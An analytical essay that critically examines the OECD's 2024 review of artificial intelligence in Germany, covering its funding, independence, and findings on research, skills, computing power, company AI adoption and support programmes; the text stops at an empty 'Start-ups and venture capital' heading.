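# The OECD's 2024 Review of Artificial Intelligence in Germany

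## What the review is and how it was made

The *OECD Artificial Intelligence Review of Germany*, published on 11 June 2024, is a study of how Germany develops, uses and governs artificial intelligence (AI) and how far the German government has carried out its national AI plan. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an association of 38 countries that collects comparable statistics and advises governments on policy. According to the OECD's *How we work*, it reviews single countries at their governments' request; these reviews can include comparisons, criticism and recommendations, but they are not binding.

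### The strategy under review

The federal AI strategy of November 2018 was one of the first of its kind in the world. The government gave it three goals: to secure Germany's competitiveness and make Germany and Europe leading places for developing and applying AI; to ensure that people develop and use AI responsibly and for the common good; and to anchor AI in society ethically, legally, culturally and institutionally through public debate and active policy. The federal ministries for research, the economy and labour (BMBF, BMWK and BMAS, by their German initials in 2024) run the strategy. The labour ministry is involved because the strategy emphasises workers, an emphasis the OECD treats as one of the strategy's key characteristics.

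In December 2020 the cabinet adopted an update. It gave more weight to the pandemic, the environment and European cooperation, and kept the government's work in five areas: "minds" (training and attracting skilled people), research, transfer and applications, the regulatory framework, and society. The cabinet also announced that funding would rise from EUR 3 billion to EUR 5 billion by 2025, according to a parliamentary question from the opposition CDU/CSU group. The extra EUR 2 billion came from the June 2020 economic stimulus package.

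Much of that increase had not reached the ministries by the time of the OECD's review. They had received EUR 3.5 billion between them, and the OECD thought it unclear whether the government would ever provide the rest. A later country note in the OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* gives the same figure and adds that EUR 3.38 billion had gone to specific projects by June 2024. (Kooperation international's *OECD-Bericht* (2025) dates the note to November 2025, but the note's survey is from 2024.) The ministries had therefore put nearly all the money they received into projects, and the shortfall was announced money that had not reached their budgets.

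Plattform Lernende Systeme, a German network of AI experts, publishes research ministry figures that separate the money promised to projects from the money the projects had actually used.

| What the figure measures | EUR billion | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Original budget, to run until 2025 | 3.0 | 2018 |
| Total the government announced | 5.0 | 2020 |
| Money in the hands of the ministries | 3.5 | late 2023 and 2024 |
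| Money assigned to projects (OECD review) | 2.8 | October 2023 |
| Money assigned to projects (Plattform Lernende Systeme) | 3.01 | January 2024 |
| Of this, money already spent | 1.97 | January 2024 |
| Money assigned to projects (OECD country note) | 3.38 | June 2024 |

The three figures for money assigned to projects rise steadily, which suggests that they measure the same thing. Most of the projects run for several years, so the gap between the money assigned and the money spent is not a problem in itself. Readers cannot work out from these documents who received how much, because the strategy does not break the money down by area or ministry.

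### How the OECD gathered its evidence

The three ministries evaluated their strategy in 2023 and 2024 and asked the OECD to support them with an international comparison. The OECD worked in two phases. From November 2022 to February 2023, its staff gathered indicators on the strategy's five areas and on a sixth, the world of work. They took data from the OECD's own AI Policy Observatory and from AI-WIPS, an OECD research programme on AI, work and skills, and filled gaps with third-party data. They then showed the ministries preliminary results and recommendations.

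In another round of fact-finding between July and October 2023, the OECD interviewed over 90 people, some in person and some remotely, and made four site visits to Germany. This round focused on how research turns into commercial products, and on sector studies of AI in the public sector, healthcare and environmental sustainability.

The finished review therefore has six thematic areas (minds, research, transfer and applications, the world of work, policy and regulation, society) plus the three sector studies. The evidence is uneven. The chapters on skills and research rely on indicators from the first round, while the sector studies and much of the material on companies rely on interviews.

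The OECD lists roughly 110 interviewees. Twenty-one are officials from ten federal ministries, and ten of those officials come from the three ministries that asked for the review. Researchers from universities and institutes make up a large share. The list also includes two trade unions, the employers' confederation, the data protection commissioner's office and AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit organisation critical of automated decision-making. The relatively few companies are SAP, Siemens, Microsoft Germany, the AI developer Aleph Alpha and a handful of smaller technology firms. No small or medium-sized manufacturer is on the list, although chambers and associations that represent such firms are. This matters for the review's claim that German business has grown weary of innovation, because that claim is about the mood in those firms.

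The OECD rates Germany's AI research much more highly than its use of AI. It praises the country's excellent research, solid computing power for scientists, "human-centred" approach that involves workers, and good position in environmentally sustainable AI. But it finds that companies, especially manufacturers, adopt AI more slowly than Europe's leaders. It also finds that venture capital (money for young, risky firms in return for a share of ownership), skilled people and usable data are scarce, that men hold most AI jobs, and that too many authorities share responsibility for policy without anyone leading it.

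Readers drew different messages from the review. In the statement that BMWK (2024) issued on the day of publication, the economy ministry's state secretary, Udo Philipp, took it to mean that the government was "on the right track". Bitkom's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2024), a paper by the German digital industry's association, agrees about basic research but takes from the review "considerable deficits" in funding for companies, computing infrastructure, skilled workers and data. The government and Bitkom disagree less about computing power than they appear to, because the research ministry's state secretary was talking about machines for researchers, and Bitkom about the computing power available for using AI in business and government.

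### How independent the review is

The three ministries whose work the OECD was reviewing commissioned the review. In the English acknowledgements, the OECD refers more softly to an "invitation" from the ministries and "financial support" from the labour ministry. The German translation on the government's strategy website, OECD (2024), uses plainer verbs: the ministries *beauftragten* (commissioned) the OECD, and the labour ministry *finanziert* (finances) the report. The English text is authoritative where the two differ, so it is not certain that the labour ministry paid the full cost.

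The German government also finances AI-WIPS, as the OECD states in the foreword, and that support comes from the labour ministry. The ministry's field is the world of work, the one thematic area in the review that is not among the five listed in the strategy. The relationship was continuing in March 2026, when the OECD's Secretary-General and a state secretary from the ministry were on the programme to open a conference together. None of this shows that anyone distorted a finding, but the OECD did have a reason to stay on good terms with a long-standing funder.

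Two features of the procedure matter more, I think it is fair to say, than the money.

The ministries saw results and recommendations halfway through the review, but the OECD does not say how they responded or whether anything changed afterwards. There is also no sign that other governments checked the draft. Member countries "play a key role in the country reviews", according to the OECD's *Members and partners*, but the acknowledgements for this review list only OECD staff, consultants and two data specialists from a Slovenian research institute.

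The policy chapter, by contrast, is critical of those who commissioned the review. In it, the OECD says that Germany's AI strategy has no roadmap with concrete steps and a timetable, hardly any targets or indicators for measuring progress, and a low budget compared with peer countries. The OECD found no formal mechanism for coordinating the AI strategy with the government's data and digital strategies, and only limited cooperation with the Länder, Germany's sixteen federal states. An office for assessing the algorithms used by security authorities, which the strategy had called for, did not yet exist. Interviewees were concerned that Germany seemed to have no strategic vision or leadership on AI. The OECD recommends that the Federal Chancellery, the head of government's office, oversee the strategy and so supervise the three ministries that had been running it.

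A consultant who only wanted to please the commissioners would not have made these criticisms. Few ministries mind being told that their budget is too small. It is more awkward to be told that the strategy lacks a roadmap and targets, but the OECD was confirming a known complaint. *Benchmarking National AI Strategies*, published by the Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, had already recorded criticism that the strategy lacked clear and measurable objectives.

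The executive summary says that the strategy "laid the foundation" for Germany's rise in AI research and that it now needs adjusting, with coordination "at the highest political level". Anyone who reads only the summary will miss the findings in chapter 6 that the budget is low and that the strategy has no roadmap.

The OECD's later country note was based on a survey and interviews with policymakers. It repeats the point about the missing roadmap but describes coordination more favourably, with ministries in regular contact and the federal and state governments in "consistent dialogue". The review, which also drew on interviews with researchers, firms and unions, was more critical of coordination. This is some evidence that interviewing a wider range of people helped the review identify problems.

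The commissioning of the review is most worrying where the review praises Germany without giving numbers, because such praise is harder to check than a count of scientific publications or supercomputers. The OECD lists Germany's human-centred approach among the country's strengths largely on the evidence of the government's own strategy, laws and programmes, and in places on the word of German officials. This evidence shows what the government intends, but not whether AI in German offices and factories is more human-centred than elsewhere.

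### What to ask of a finding

When a finding has a number, it is useful to ask what the OECD counted, which countries it compared Germany with, which year the data cover, and whether another measure would change Germany's rank. The claim that Germany's AI budget is low is a good one to try these questions on.

The OECD puts German public investment in AI at EUR 6 per person per year, compared with 6.5 in the United Kingdom, 6.6 in France and 7.5 in the United States. The German figure is consistent with dividing EUR 3.5 billion by about 84 million inhabitants and the seven years from 2019 to 2025. Using the EUR 5 billion that the government had announced would raise the figure to roughly EUR 8.5 and move Germany from last to first among the four countries. Using only what projects had spent by January 2024, over five years, would lower it to less than EUR 5. In an answer to parliament, the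 federal government gave its total investment in AI for 2022 and 2023 as EUR 1.54 billion, or about EUR 9 per person per year.

Using the EUR 3.5 billion figure is defensible, since a government cannot invest money it never hands out. But the OECD describes the French figure as a commitment and the British one as an allocation, and it does not show that either country had paid its money out. The American figure covers only research and development, while the German strategy also pays for things like advice to small firms. A difference of 50 or 60 cents is therefore weak evidence that Germany spends too little on AI, though it may well do so.

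The OECD also relies on expert opinion to support its recommendation to spend more, so it matters who the experts are. For the view that investment should match that of China and the United States, it cites a position paper from the Humboldt Foundation, whose AI professorships receive funding under the federal strategy.

German companies use AI more than the EU average but less than the EU's leaders, so the same result can look good or bad depending on which countries Germany is compared with. The OECD began collecting indicators in November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out, and published the review nineteen months later. It updated some parts, including the budget figures, so the date of each figure needs checking separately.

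Germany's rank in supercomputing depends on the measure. In the OECD's charts, it is third in the world by number of machines on the Top500 list, a leader by number of machines used for science and research, and fifth by the performance of those research machines. The OECD has since built an AI Index, which combines the observatory's existing indicators with new ones in a common framework for all countries. This makes it harder to pick a measure that flatters one country, although a composite score depends on how its makers weight the parts.

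## Checking the findings on research, skills and computing power

### Research

Germany's rank in AI research depends less on the choice of measure than its rank in supercomputing does. According to the OECD, German institutions produced about 31,105 AI publications in 2023, 26% more than in 2018. This placed Germany fifth, behind the United States, China, the United Kingdom and India. Germany ranks fourth by citations, the OECD's measure of quality, in the main text of the research chapter, but fifth in the chapter's summary box.

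The publications come from Scopus, a database of academic literature owned by the publisher Elsevier. Elsevier identifies AI papers by searching for keywords such as "back-propagation algorithm" and "neural networks learning", so the total depends heavily on the list of keywords. The Expert Commission on Research and Innovation (EFI), a group of professors who advise the federal government, also used Scopus. EFI's *Entwicklung und Anwendung von künstlicher Intelligenz in Deutschland und Europa* (2026), a chapter of its annual report, puts the German total for 2024 at 14,415, less than half the OECD's figure for the year before. The two teams probably defined AI differently, or credited papers with authors in several countries differently, since German output is unlikely to have halved in a year.

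Germany nevertheless ranks fifth in both counts, behind the same four countries, although EFI has China first and India ahead of the United Kingdom. Its rank is therefore fairly safe to quote, but the number of publications means little without a definition of what was counted.

There is no agreed definition of AI research. Beckert and Kroll (2024), in *Definition of the research and innovation field of "Artificial Intelligence"*, compared eight earlier studies that count AI publications and found that none of the keyword lists covered the whole field. They add that readers often learn little about AI from country comparisons beyond the ranking. The publication figures from Plattform Lernende Systeme can't be used to check the review independently, because the network takes them from the OECD's AI Index, which also uses Scopus.

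In February 2024, four months before the review came out, EFI commission member Carolin Häussler said that China and the United States dominate the development of AI technology while Germany and the EU fall behind. Her statement appears in Stifterverband's *Schlüsseltechnologie künstliche Intelligenz* (2024), the press release on that year's EFI report. A difference between measuring research and measuring technology can only partly explain why the OECD and EFI reached different verdicts, because Häussler's comparison covered scientific publications as well as patents.

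Part of the difference is between a rank and a trend. If Germany publishes 26% more while world output doubles, its share of the total falls by more than a third, and it may still be fifth. Figures in Max Planck Society's *AI under pressure* show a shift of this kind for Europe as a whole. From 2005 to 2015 the EU produced 37% of AI publications, China 34% and the United States 29%. By 2021 the EU was down to 30% and China up to 42%. (The three shares add up to 100% both times, so they are apparently shares of what the three published together, and the fall in the EU's share of world output may look different.)

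The rest of the difference lies in what happens after publication, which EFI examined further than the OECD's research chapter did. Between 2020 and 2022, applicants from Germany filed 1,709 AI patent applications at the European Patent Office or through the international patent system. That was the most in the EU, but EFI puts Germany well behind the United States, China, Japan and South Korea. *Owning the Intelligence* (2025), a study of AI patents from 2010 to 2023, also finds that Europe has a limited share.

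Germany also produces few leading AI models. Of the 24 notable models the EU produced between 2023 and 2025, nine were German and eleven French. The German ones came mostly from research institutions, often with American partners. EFI concludes that Germany and the EU are capable in research, middling in patented inventions and comparatively poor at developing innovative products.

The OECD would probably not dispute much of this, since it also rates German research above German use of AI. But the evidence supports the phrase "global leader in AI research" in the OECD's executive summary only if fifth place counts as leading. The strongest support for the phrase comes from particular fields. By citations, the OECD ranks Germany third in robotics and automation, fourth in both computer vision and language processing, and fifth in artificial neural networks, the technique behind generative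 AI. German researchers have followed the field's shift towards generative AI, which was the subject of 13.4% of their AI publications in 2024, compared with 16.9% in the United States and 8.7% in China, according to EFI.

It is harder to tell whether the federal AI strategy deserves the credit. The research ministry's funding for AI research rose from EUR 20.5 million in 2018 to EUR 280.4 million in 2022, and the ministry planned EUR 427.2 million for 2023. Publications grew by a quarter over roughly the same period, but they grew in other countries too, and new funding takes years to produce papers. In 2026 EFI noted that nobody had yet robustly evaluated the effects of public AI funding in Germany and Europe. The review's claim that the strategy "laid the foundation" for German research is plausible but untested. Interviewees also told the OECD that the six national AI research centres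 did not yet act as a network, and that funding was slow and bureaucratic. The OECD advises Germany to fund good proposals that EU assessors have approved but the EU cannot afford, which would avoid a second assessment.

### Skills

The strategy's clearest success is hiring professors. The government wanted at least 100 additional AI professorships by 2025 and reached that number in 2022. By 2023 it had funded 150, and the OECD breaks that figure down by programme.

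| Programme | Additional AI professorships |
|---|---|
| Tenure-track programme | 85 |
| Five AI competence centres at universities | 24 |
| Alexander von Humboldt Professorships for AI | 18 |
| Universities together with non-university research institutions | 15 |
| German Research Foundation programmes | 8 |
| **Total** | **150** |

More than half of the 150 funded posts come from the tenure-track programme, which gives younger academics a route to a permanent chair. Without it the total would be 65, well short of the target. The OECD does not estimate how many of these posts universities would have given to AI researchers anyway, or how many AI professors left in the same years, so the net growth in AI professors could be smaller than 150.

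Germany's rank for AI degree programmes depends on whether the count is adjusted for population. In December 2022 German universities offered 50 full AI degrees, of which 20 were bachelor's and 30 were master's. The OECD compared Germany with Austria, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Germany came second of the seven by number of programmes and second to last per head.

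Germany has the largest population of the seven, and its 50 programmes for about 84 million people amount to 0.6 per million. Austria, with about nine million people, needs only six programmes for a higher rate. Neither rank is a good measure of how many AI specialists Germany trains. The OECD had no figures for student numbers, so a course with 30 students counts as much as one with 500. It also counted only degrees with "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" or their abbreviations in the title, which leaves out computer science degrees that consist largely of AI.

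The findings on the language and length of AI degrees are more useful. More than two-thirds of the degrees are taught in German, which puts off students who do not speak it. German universities also concentrate on full degrees, while universities in France tend to offer one-year master's programmes and those in Switzerland's non-German-speaking regions tend to offer certificate courses. The OECD therefore recommends more degrees in English and short intensive courses for professionals.

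LinkedIn profiles cited in the review indicate that more people with AI skills move to Germany than leave, though the chapter gives no figure for the gain and the data cover only LinkedIn members. Even so, AI jobs are slow to fill. After three months, a German IT vacancy that asks for AI skills is almost 20% more likely than the average IT vacancy to still be online.

The OECD takes this as a sign of a persistent shortage. It is more cautious in its chapter on work, where it accepts that the common story of a large AI skills shortage "might be true" but finds no robust national data on supply or demand, because Germany's official forecasts cover occupations, not AI skills. Fewer than 0.4% of German job advertisements required AI skills in 2022, half the American share. Even in such a small market, a shortage could hold companies back, and employers do complain of one, but the review does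 not establish its size. The OECD sensibly recommends a dedicated study.

The gender gap is better documented. In 2023, 41% of German AI publications had at least one female author, up from 33% in 2018, but women alone wrote only 7%, while men alone wrote 58%. According to the OECD, the gap is wider than in France or the United States. An algorithm guessed the authors' gender from their data, and the OECD calls the indicator experimental. At the six national AI research centres, women made up 14% of researchers and principal investigators, and none of the centres had a female head in January 2023. Women also made up only 21.8% of first-year computer science students in 2021. The OECD recommends larger programmes aimed at women in AI, better childcare and changes to the way Germany taxes couples, which discourages many women from working more.

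Germany has more than 300 regulated profiles for vocational training, and updating one often takes one to two years, while AI changes every few months. The experts the OECD interviewed were not especially worried, since the regulations set minimum standards without prescribing particular technologies, and employers and schools can add AI whenever they like. The review has little evidence on whether they do. Updates are slow elsewhere too. *Developing Vocational Education and Training with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a lifelong-learning.lu notice of a new report on the subject, describes the process as often long and expensive.

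The advice on visas concerned an amended Skilled Immigration Act that was only just coming into force, in stages between November 2023 and June 2024. The act lowered salary thresholds and allowed IT specialists to qualify for an EU Blue Card, a work and residence permit, through experience alone. The OECD welcomed it but warned that few immigration offices had digitised their files and that many still posted paper documents to one another.

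The review's figures on migration and vacancies stop in 2023, before most of the act applied, so they cannot show whether it helped. Later evidence is indirect. In its *Report on Research, Innovation and Technological Performance in Germany* (2026), EFI still calls for simpler and faster immigration of skilled workers. It supports the government's planned Work-and-Stay Agency, which could handle entry, recognition of qualifications and residence permits in one place. EFI also finds that Germany attracts foreign students and keeps many of them, but that they still face obstacles when entering the workforce. If so, offering more degrees taught in English will help less than the OECD hopes unless graduates can also move into jobs more easily.

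### Computing power

The OECD ranked Germany's supercomputing in three ways, all using the November 2023 Top500, a list of the world's leading supercomputers that owners join voluntarily.

| Measure | Germany's result | Rank | Ahead of Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| All machines on the list | 36 | 3rd | United States (161), China (104) |
| Machines for academia and research | 33 | 2nd | United States (69) |
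| Combined performance of the academic machines | – | 5th | United States, Finland and two others |

The OECD ranks Germany second by number of academic supercomputers but fifth by their combined speed. Finland is not among the ten countries with the most such machines, but it ranks above Germany on speed because it has LUMI, a very powerful European supercomputer. A simple count gives LUMI the same weight as a much slower machine. Combined speed is also a flawed measure, because nobody can run one job across ten separate supercomputers. Ten small machines are therefore no substitute for one large one with the same total speed.

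As the OECD warns, none of these figures measures AI capacity. The list does not separate machines suited to AI from the rest, and a supercomputer may spend most of its time on climate models or astrophysics. The speed test is also a poor match for AI work, because it has computers solve a large system of linear equations at high numerical precision, whereas developers usually train AI models at lower precision on specialised chips. Some countries have also not submitted their machines consistently in recent years, which makes those that have look stronger by comparison.

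The list is more informative about who has the machines. Nearly all of Germany's machines serve universities and research institutes. Industry has hardly any, and the government has none.

Only 7% of German AI start-ups used public computing infrastructure, while 84% used private cloud providers, according to a 2023 study by Christian Rammer that the OECD cites. The access rules explain much of this difference. The Gauss Centre for Supercomputing, which combines the three national centres in Stuttgart, Jülich and Munich, is mainly for pre-commercial research, and companies may not use the results commercially. Applicants also face heavy paperwork and long waits, and often have to find a research partner first. A start-up with a product to sell will usually rent from a cloud company, typically an American one, because German alternatives are often unavailable, awkward to use or too expensive.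 The 7% is therefore weak evidence about demand for public computing. Some start-ups would presumably use public machines if the rules were easier, but we cannot tell how many from Rammer's figures.

The OECD therefore advises Germany first to compare its supply of AI computing power with what researchers, companies and public bodies need now and will need in future. Canada and the United Kingdom had already carried out such reviews. The OECD then recommends reserving part of the public capacity for start-ups and small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), with a simpler application process, and offering technical help and training along with computing time.

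The government had started on the last two points. In November 2022 the research ministry helped set up four AI service centres, which give SMEs and start-ups free computing time and advice. Each centre has at least EUR 10 million for five years. The OECD describes the centres in the same chapter but does not assess whether they are big enough, so it is hard to tell how much more Germany should reserve.

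The case for technical help rests mainly on interviews in which people who work with AI described a shortage of specialists to run the computers. In support, the OECD reports that about 25% of German IT job advertisements in 2023 contained keywords related to AI computing, up from 12% in 2019. This statistic is doubtful, because in the skills chapter only 1.5% of IT advertisements ask for AI skills, so the 25% must include many ordinary IT jobs.

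Germany's public computing capacity has grown a great deal since the review. The OECD expected JUPITER, a very large new supercomputer at Jülich, to start operating in 2024. By December 2025, the JUPITER AI Factory was one of nine AI factories operating in the EU. These centres combine a European supercomputer with expert staff and are meant especially for start-ups, SMEs and scientists. This is close to what the OECD had recommended.

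EFI estimates the Jülich site's computing power at about 24,000 "H100 equivalents", a unit based on Nvidia's H100 AI chip, and that of all publicly documented large data centres in Germany at about 26,000. If the two figures are comparable, Jülich holds about nine-tenths of the national total. That total is surely too low, because the underlying data cover only 10 to 20% of the world's large data centres. EFI advises using the data only to compare countries, and they show that Germany and its European neighbours have orders of magnitude less computing power than the United States.

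In February 2024, EFI complained that Germany lacked the computing power to train and run AI models. Like Bitkom's complaint, this does not contradict the OECD's praise, which was for the computers scientists use. JUPITER eases the shortage more for researchers than for companies. Most AI computing power in Germany is still in public hands, and EFI points out that EU state aid rules allow private firms to use it only for pre-competitive work. The OECD described much the same barrier two years earlier.

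Private projects could add more computing power. Deutsche Telekom has announced a data centre with an estimated 20,000 H100 equivalents, and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the Schwarz retail group, has announced one with up to 100,000 AI chips. The European Commission also wants five "AI gigafactories", each with about 100,000 H100 equivalents and costing EUR 3 billion to 5 billion. In 2025, 76 consortia expressed interest.

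EFI is sceptical about the gigafactories. The planned public money covers only part of the initial investment, yet the chips last three to five years. Electricity can make up half of a data centre's running costs, which is a particular problem in Germany. Connecting a data centre to the German grid takes up to seven years on average. It is also unclear who would use the gigafactories. In the United States, companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta use much of the computing capacity, and Europe has no equivalent companies. Many customers would be firms with little AI experience, which would need software and advice as well as chips.

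That is a good reason to follow the OECD's advice on technical help, and an even better reason to find out what companies need before building. EFI nonetheless wants the EU to aim for 10 to 15% of the world's computing power within five years. The target would make Europe less dependent on American providers, but it is based on what competitors are building, whereas the OECD would start from what German users need.

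## Checking the findings on the use of AI in companies

### How many firms used AI in 2023

The OECD takes its main figure on companies from an EU-wide survey of firms with ten or more employees. In 2023, 12% of German firms used at least one AI system, up from 10.6% in 2021 and above the EU average of 8%. AI use increased with firm size, from 10% of small firms (10 to 49 employees) to 16% of medium-sized firms (50 to 249) and over a third of large ones. Germany was above the EU average in every sector, including manufacturing, but below the average of the five leading countries.

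Three German surveys gave results similar to the EU survey's. In June 2023 the ifo Institute, an economic research institute in Munich, found that 13.3% of firms used AI. The German Chamber of Commerce and Industry (DIHK) surveyed 4,073 companies and found 14%, and Bitkom found 15%. The four surveys used different samples and their results were within three percentage points of one another, so the overall level for 2023 is fairly reliable. How firms used AI is less clear, because ifo and the DIHK did not record whether firms used it in products, in customer service or in the back office. The ifo and DIHK results for manufacturing also differ from the EU survey's, which matters because the OECD thinks Germany is slow in that sector.

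The OECD also cites an American figure of 3.9% for 2023, which makes German firms look three times as likely to use AI as American ones. But the US Census Bureau asked whether firms used AI to produce goods and services. A company that used it only to sort invoices could answer no to that question and still count as an AI user in the EU survey. The figures also depend on weighting. McElheran and colleagues, whose study the OECD cites, found that about 6% of American firms used AI in 2018. When they weighted firms by employment, so that a firm with 5,000 workers counted 500 times as much as one with ten, the figure was just over 18%. The German figure would also be well above 12% if weighted this way, given how many large firms used AI.

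### Whether Germany has caught up

The OECD wrote that Germany "might be at a turning point" in AI adoption, and this has proved right. In 2026, 37% of German firms with at least ten employees used AI, three times the share in 2023, according to *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), a press release from the Federal Statistical Office (Destatis). AI use has grown quickly in other countries too. The Danish figures below come from B.T.'s *Danske virksomheder bruger i stigende grad kunstig intelligens* (2026), a newspaper report on official statistics, and the Finnish ones from Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026).

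| Share of firms using AI | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 12% | 26% | 37% |
| Denmark | 15% | 42% | 59% |
| Finland | – | 38% | 55% |

The gap to Denmark grew from 3 percentage points in 2023 to 16 in 2025 and 22 in 2026. The gap to Finland grew from 12 points in 2025 to 18 in 2026. But gaps in percentage points almost always widen when countries grow fast from different starting levels. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of companies using AI rose by 42% in Germany, 40% in Denmark and 45% in Finland. Germany therefore lost ground to Denmark mainly between 2023 and 2025 and has roughly kept pace since. In 2026, Germany was at about the level Finland had reached a year earlier. The EU average of 8% is too old to show how Germany now compares with the EU.

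The mix of industries could explain only a small part of the gap. In Finland, 96% of firms in publishing, content production and ICT (information and communication technology) services use AI. Germany's ICT sector produces only 4.6% of gross value added, which puts the country in the lower middle of the EU, according to ifo Institut's *Deutschland schlecht auf KI-Boom vorbereitet* (2026). But if ICT firms made up five percentage points more of all German firms, and 96% of them used AI, the share of German firms using AI would rise by only about three points.

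Private surveys give much higher German figures. Bitkom's *Erstmals nutzt die Mehrheit der Unternehmen KI* (2026) puts the share at 57%, and *Unternehmen mit KI-Nutzung jetzt in der Mehrheit* (2026), a news report from June, puts it at 54.5%. Comparing Bitkom's 57% with the official Finnish 55% would make Germany appear to be ahead. Bitkom's figure is 20 points higher than Destatis's, partly because it covers only firms with 20 or more employees, as dpa-AFX's *Mehrheit der Unternehmen nutzt KI* (2026) mentions, and so leaves out many of the firms that use AI least. This probably does not explain the whole gap. Nine in ten firms in Bitkom's survey also see themselves as only at the beginning with AI, so a high share of users does not mean that they use it much.

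Smaller firms in particular are still holding back from using AI, according to *Befragung zu IT-Technologien*, a news agency report on the official German survey. *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity*, Colajanni's (2026) paper for the European association of chambers of commerce, shows that SMEs lagged behind larger firms in every country she studied between 2021 and 2025. The OECD's focus on SMEs is therefore reasonable, but the gap between smaller and larger firms cannot alone explain why Germany trails Denmark, which has one too.

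The economic effect of Germany's lag in AI use is uncertain. Colajanni finds that labour productivity is higher where more firms use AI, especially for image recognition and process automation, but this may be because more productive firms adopt AI sooner. The OECD calls the international literature inconclusive, but cites one German study that attributes about 6% of the business sector's annual cost savings in 2019 to AI.

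### Why firms hold back

The OECD's explanation begins with limited digitisation, which leaves firms with little usable data. For example, a manufacturer that wants software to predict machine failures needs long series of sensor readings and a record of past breakdowns. Many SMEs have too little of this data or have it in formats that are hard to combine. They may still manage a trial with a small sample, but the project then stalls because they lack the data and staff to run and retrain the system in daily production.

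The evidence for the first link is mixed. The OECD cites the government's 2022 digitisation index, which puts German companies of every size significantly below the EU average. It also cites a Eurostat measure that ranks German SMEs as the seventh most digitally advanced in the EU, which is hard to reconcile with the index. Finland and Denmark are among the six countries ahead of Germany in the Eurostat ranking. That fits the idea that digitalisation helps companies adopt AI, but the ranking also suggests that Germany is doing well, with only a few countries ahead of it.

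The OECD bases its claim that most industrial projects stall at the trial stage on interviews with one research transfer institution. Two institutes of the Fraunhofer Society, Germany's large applied research organisation, offer a comparison, since they help companies try out AI free of charge. About 250 companies had taken part, and just over 30% of the projects had produced an AI system that the company put into operation. Some of the rest were only workshops or feasibility checks, and a check is also useful when it leads a company to drop a bad idea.

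Employers name the shortage of AI skills as the main obstacle to using AI. Returns are also hard to predict because each factory has its own machines and processes and often needs a customised system, and because firms know of few successful examples. In the EU, over a third of the equipment manufacturers that use AI develop their own systems or adapt commercial ones, while firms in most other sectors buy ready-made products.

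Legal worries add to the problem. In a survey by the research institute ZEW, 76% of companies called uncertainty about data protection very or somewhat important, though a company could choose "somewhat important" for a minor concern. Small firms often have nobody who can work out what the rules require. Firms with niche products also fear that competitors could gain access to their know-how through an AI system. The OECD advises data protection authorities to publish clear guidance and help innovative firms comply, and it wants similar guidance on trade secrets and the EU AI Act. Such guidance costs little and seems well targeted, because a firm that is unsure what the law allows may drop a legal project.

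The claim that German firms are "too successful to innovate" is the least convincing explanation. It comes from the OECD's interviews, which included no small or medium-sized manufacturers. German manufacturing had 397 industrial robots per 10,000 employees in 2021, the highest density in Europe, so its managers are not afraid of new machines. The share of firms using AI then tripled in three years, which is faster than attitudes usually change.

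The supply of ready-made generative AI did change. A firm can use a chatbot to draft letters or translate manuals without first collecting its own data, so it can skip most of the OECD's chain. The OECD's interviewees expected standardised products to spread quickly among SMEs for this reason. Much of the growth since 2023 probably comes from such products. If so, the rise to 37% does not prove that factories have solved their data problem, and the OECD's account of industrial AI may still hold.

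### Gaia-X and shared data

Sharing data is one way to address a shortage of it. Gaia-X, a European project that Germany backs, is meant to let companies and researchers exchange data and use cloud services under common technical rules, without one central operator. Participants list their data in a shared catalogue. Data spaces apply the same idea to single industries. They are controlled environments in which, for example, a machine builder and its suppliers can exchange production data. In 2023, the economy ministry set aside EUR 152 million for one such project, Manufacturing-X.

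The federal AI strategy provides EUR 512 million for data infrastructure and Gaia-X. About EUR 117 million went to a funding competition for 2021 to 2024, whose winners include OpenGPT-X, a language model project. The OECD found that few people in German AI knew much about Gaia-X, and that nobody tracked which of its datasets were relevant to AI or who used them. Without such records, nobody can tell whether the project has given AI developers any data they could not have got elsewhere.

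The OECD recommends publicising Gaia-X, assessing which datasets are most valuable for AI, and labelling them so that they are easy to find. The assessment should come first, since there is little point in publicising Gaia-X before anyone knows which data it offers are useful. Data sharing also does less for the firms with the biggest problems, because a company that has not digitised its records has nothing to contribute, and one that fears for its trade secrets will be reluctant to join. The OECD therefore also advises helping SMEs to put their data in order, and passing a law requiring public bodies at all levels to publish non-sensitive data in open formats. Open government data would help developers train models on German text, but manufacturers could not use it to find out why their machines break down.

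### Support programmes

According to the OECD, the strategy had allocated EUR 166 million to moving AI from research into business, or 8% of all the money allocated so far. The percentage looks too high, because EUR 166 million is 8% of about EUR 2.1 billion but only 6% of the EUR 2.8 billion assigned to projects by October 2023. Either share is small for a country whose main weakness, in the OECD's view, is the use of AI rather than research.

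Since 2020 the research ministry has paid about half the cost of SMEs' joint AI projects with universities or start-ups, up to EUR 1 million per project. At the time of the review, it had supported 61 projects involving 107 SMEs, and each round drew six to eight times more applications than it could fund. Few projects had finished, so there were no results to judge. The programme funds research that is new by international standards, so a firm that only wants to use an existing product doesn't qualify.

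The government mostly offers ordinary firms advice. In 2023, 30 regional centres served SMEs with a network of about 80 AI trainers. Another 12 centres, under a EUR 125 million programme, advised companies on digitalisation and AI. Interviewees told the OECD that the offers were so scattered that many firms did not know about them. The OECD gives no survey figure for this. It mostly lists what each programme offers and, apart from Fraunhofer's 30%, reports hardly any outcomes.

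The firms that overlook the support are probably different from those applying for the heavily oversubscribed grants. SMEs with their own researchers know how to find a grant, while a small company that has never worked with a university may not know that free advice exists. The OECD wants the government to make its programmes more visible through an online self-assessment that directs each firm to suitable support, and a searchable catalogue of successful examples. More publicity makes sense for the advice centres if they have spare capacity, but for the grants it would only lead to more rejections unless funding also increased.

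The OECD also recommends more money for grants, along with tax credits for AI research, training and better data. Its most specific proposal is a voucher of EUR 5,000 to 10,000 that an SME could use to pay a consultant to adapt generative AI to its business. One grant of EUR 1 million would pay for 100 to 200 vouchers. The idea is less persuasive now than it was in 2024 because 37% of firms already use AI, so many vouchers would go to companies that would have bought the help anyway. The government would do better to reserve them for small firms that have not started using AI.

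### Start-ups and venture capital

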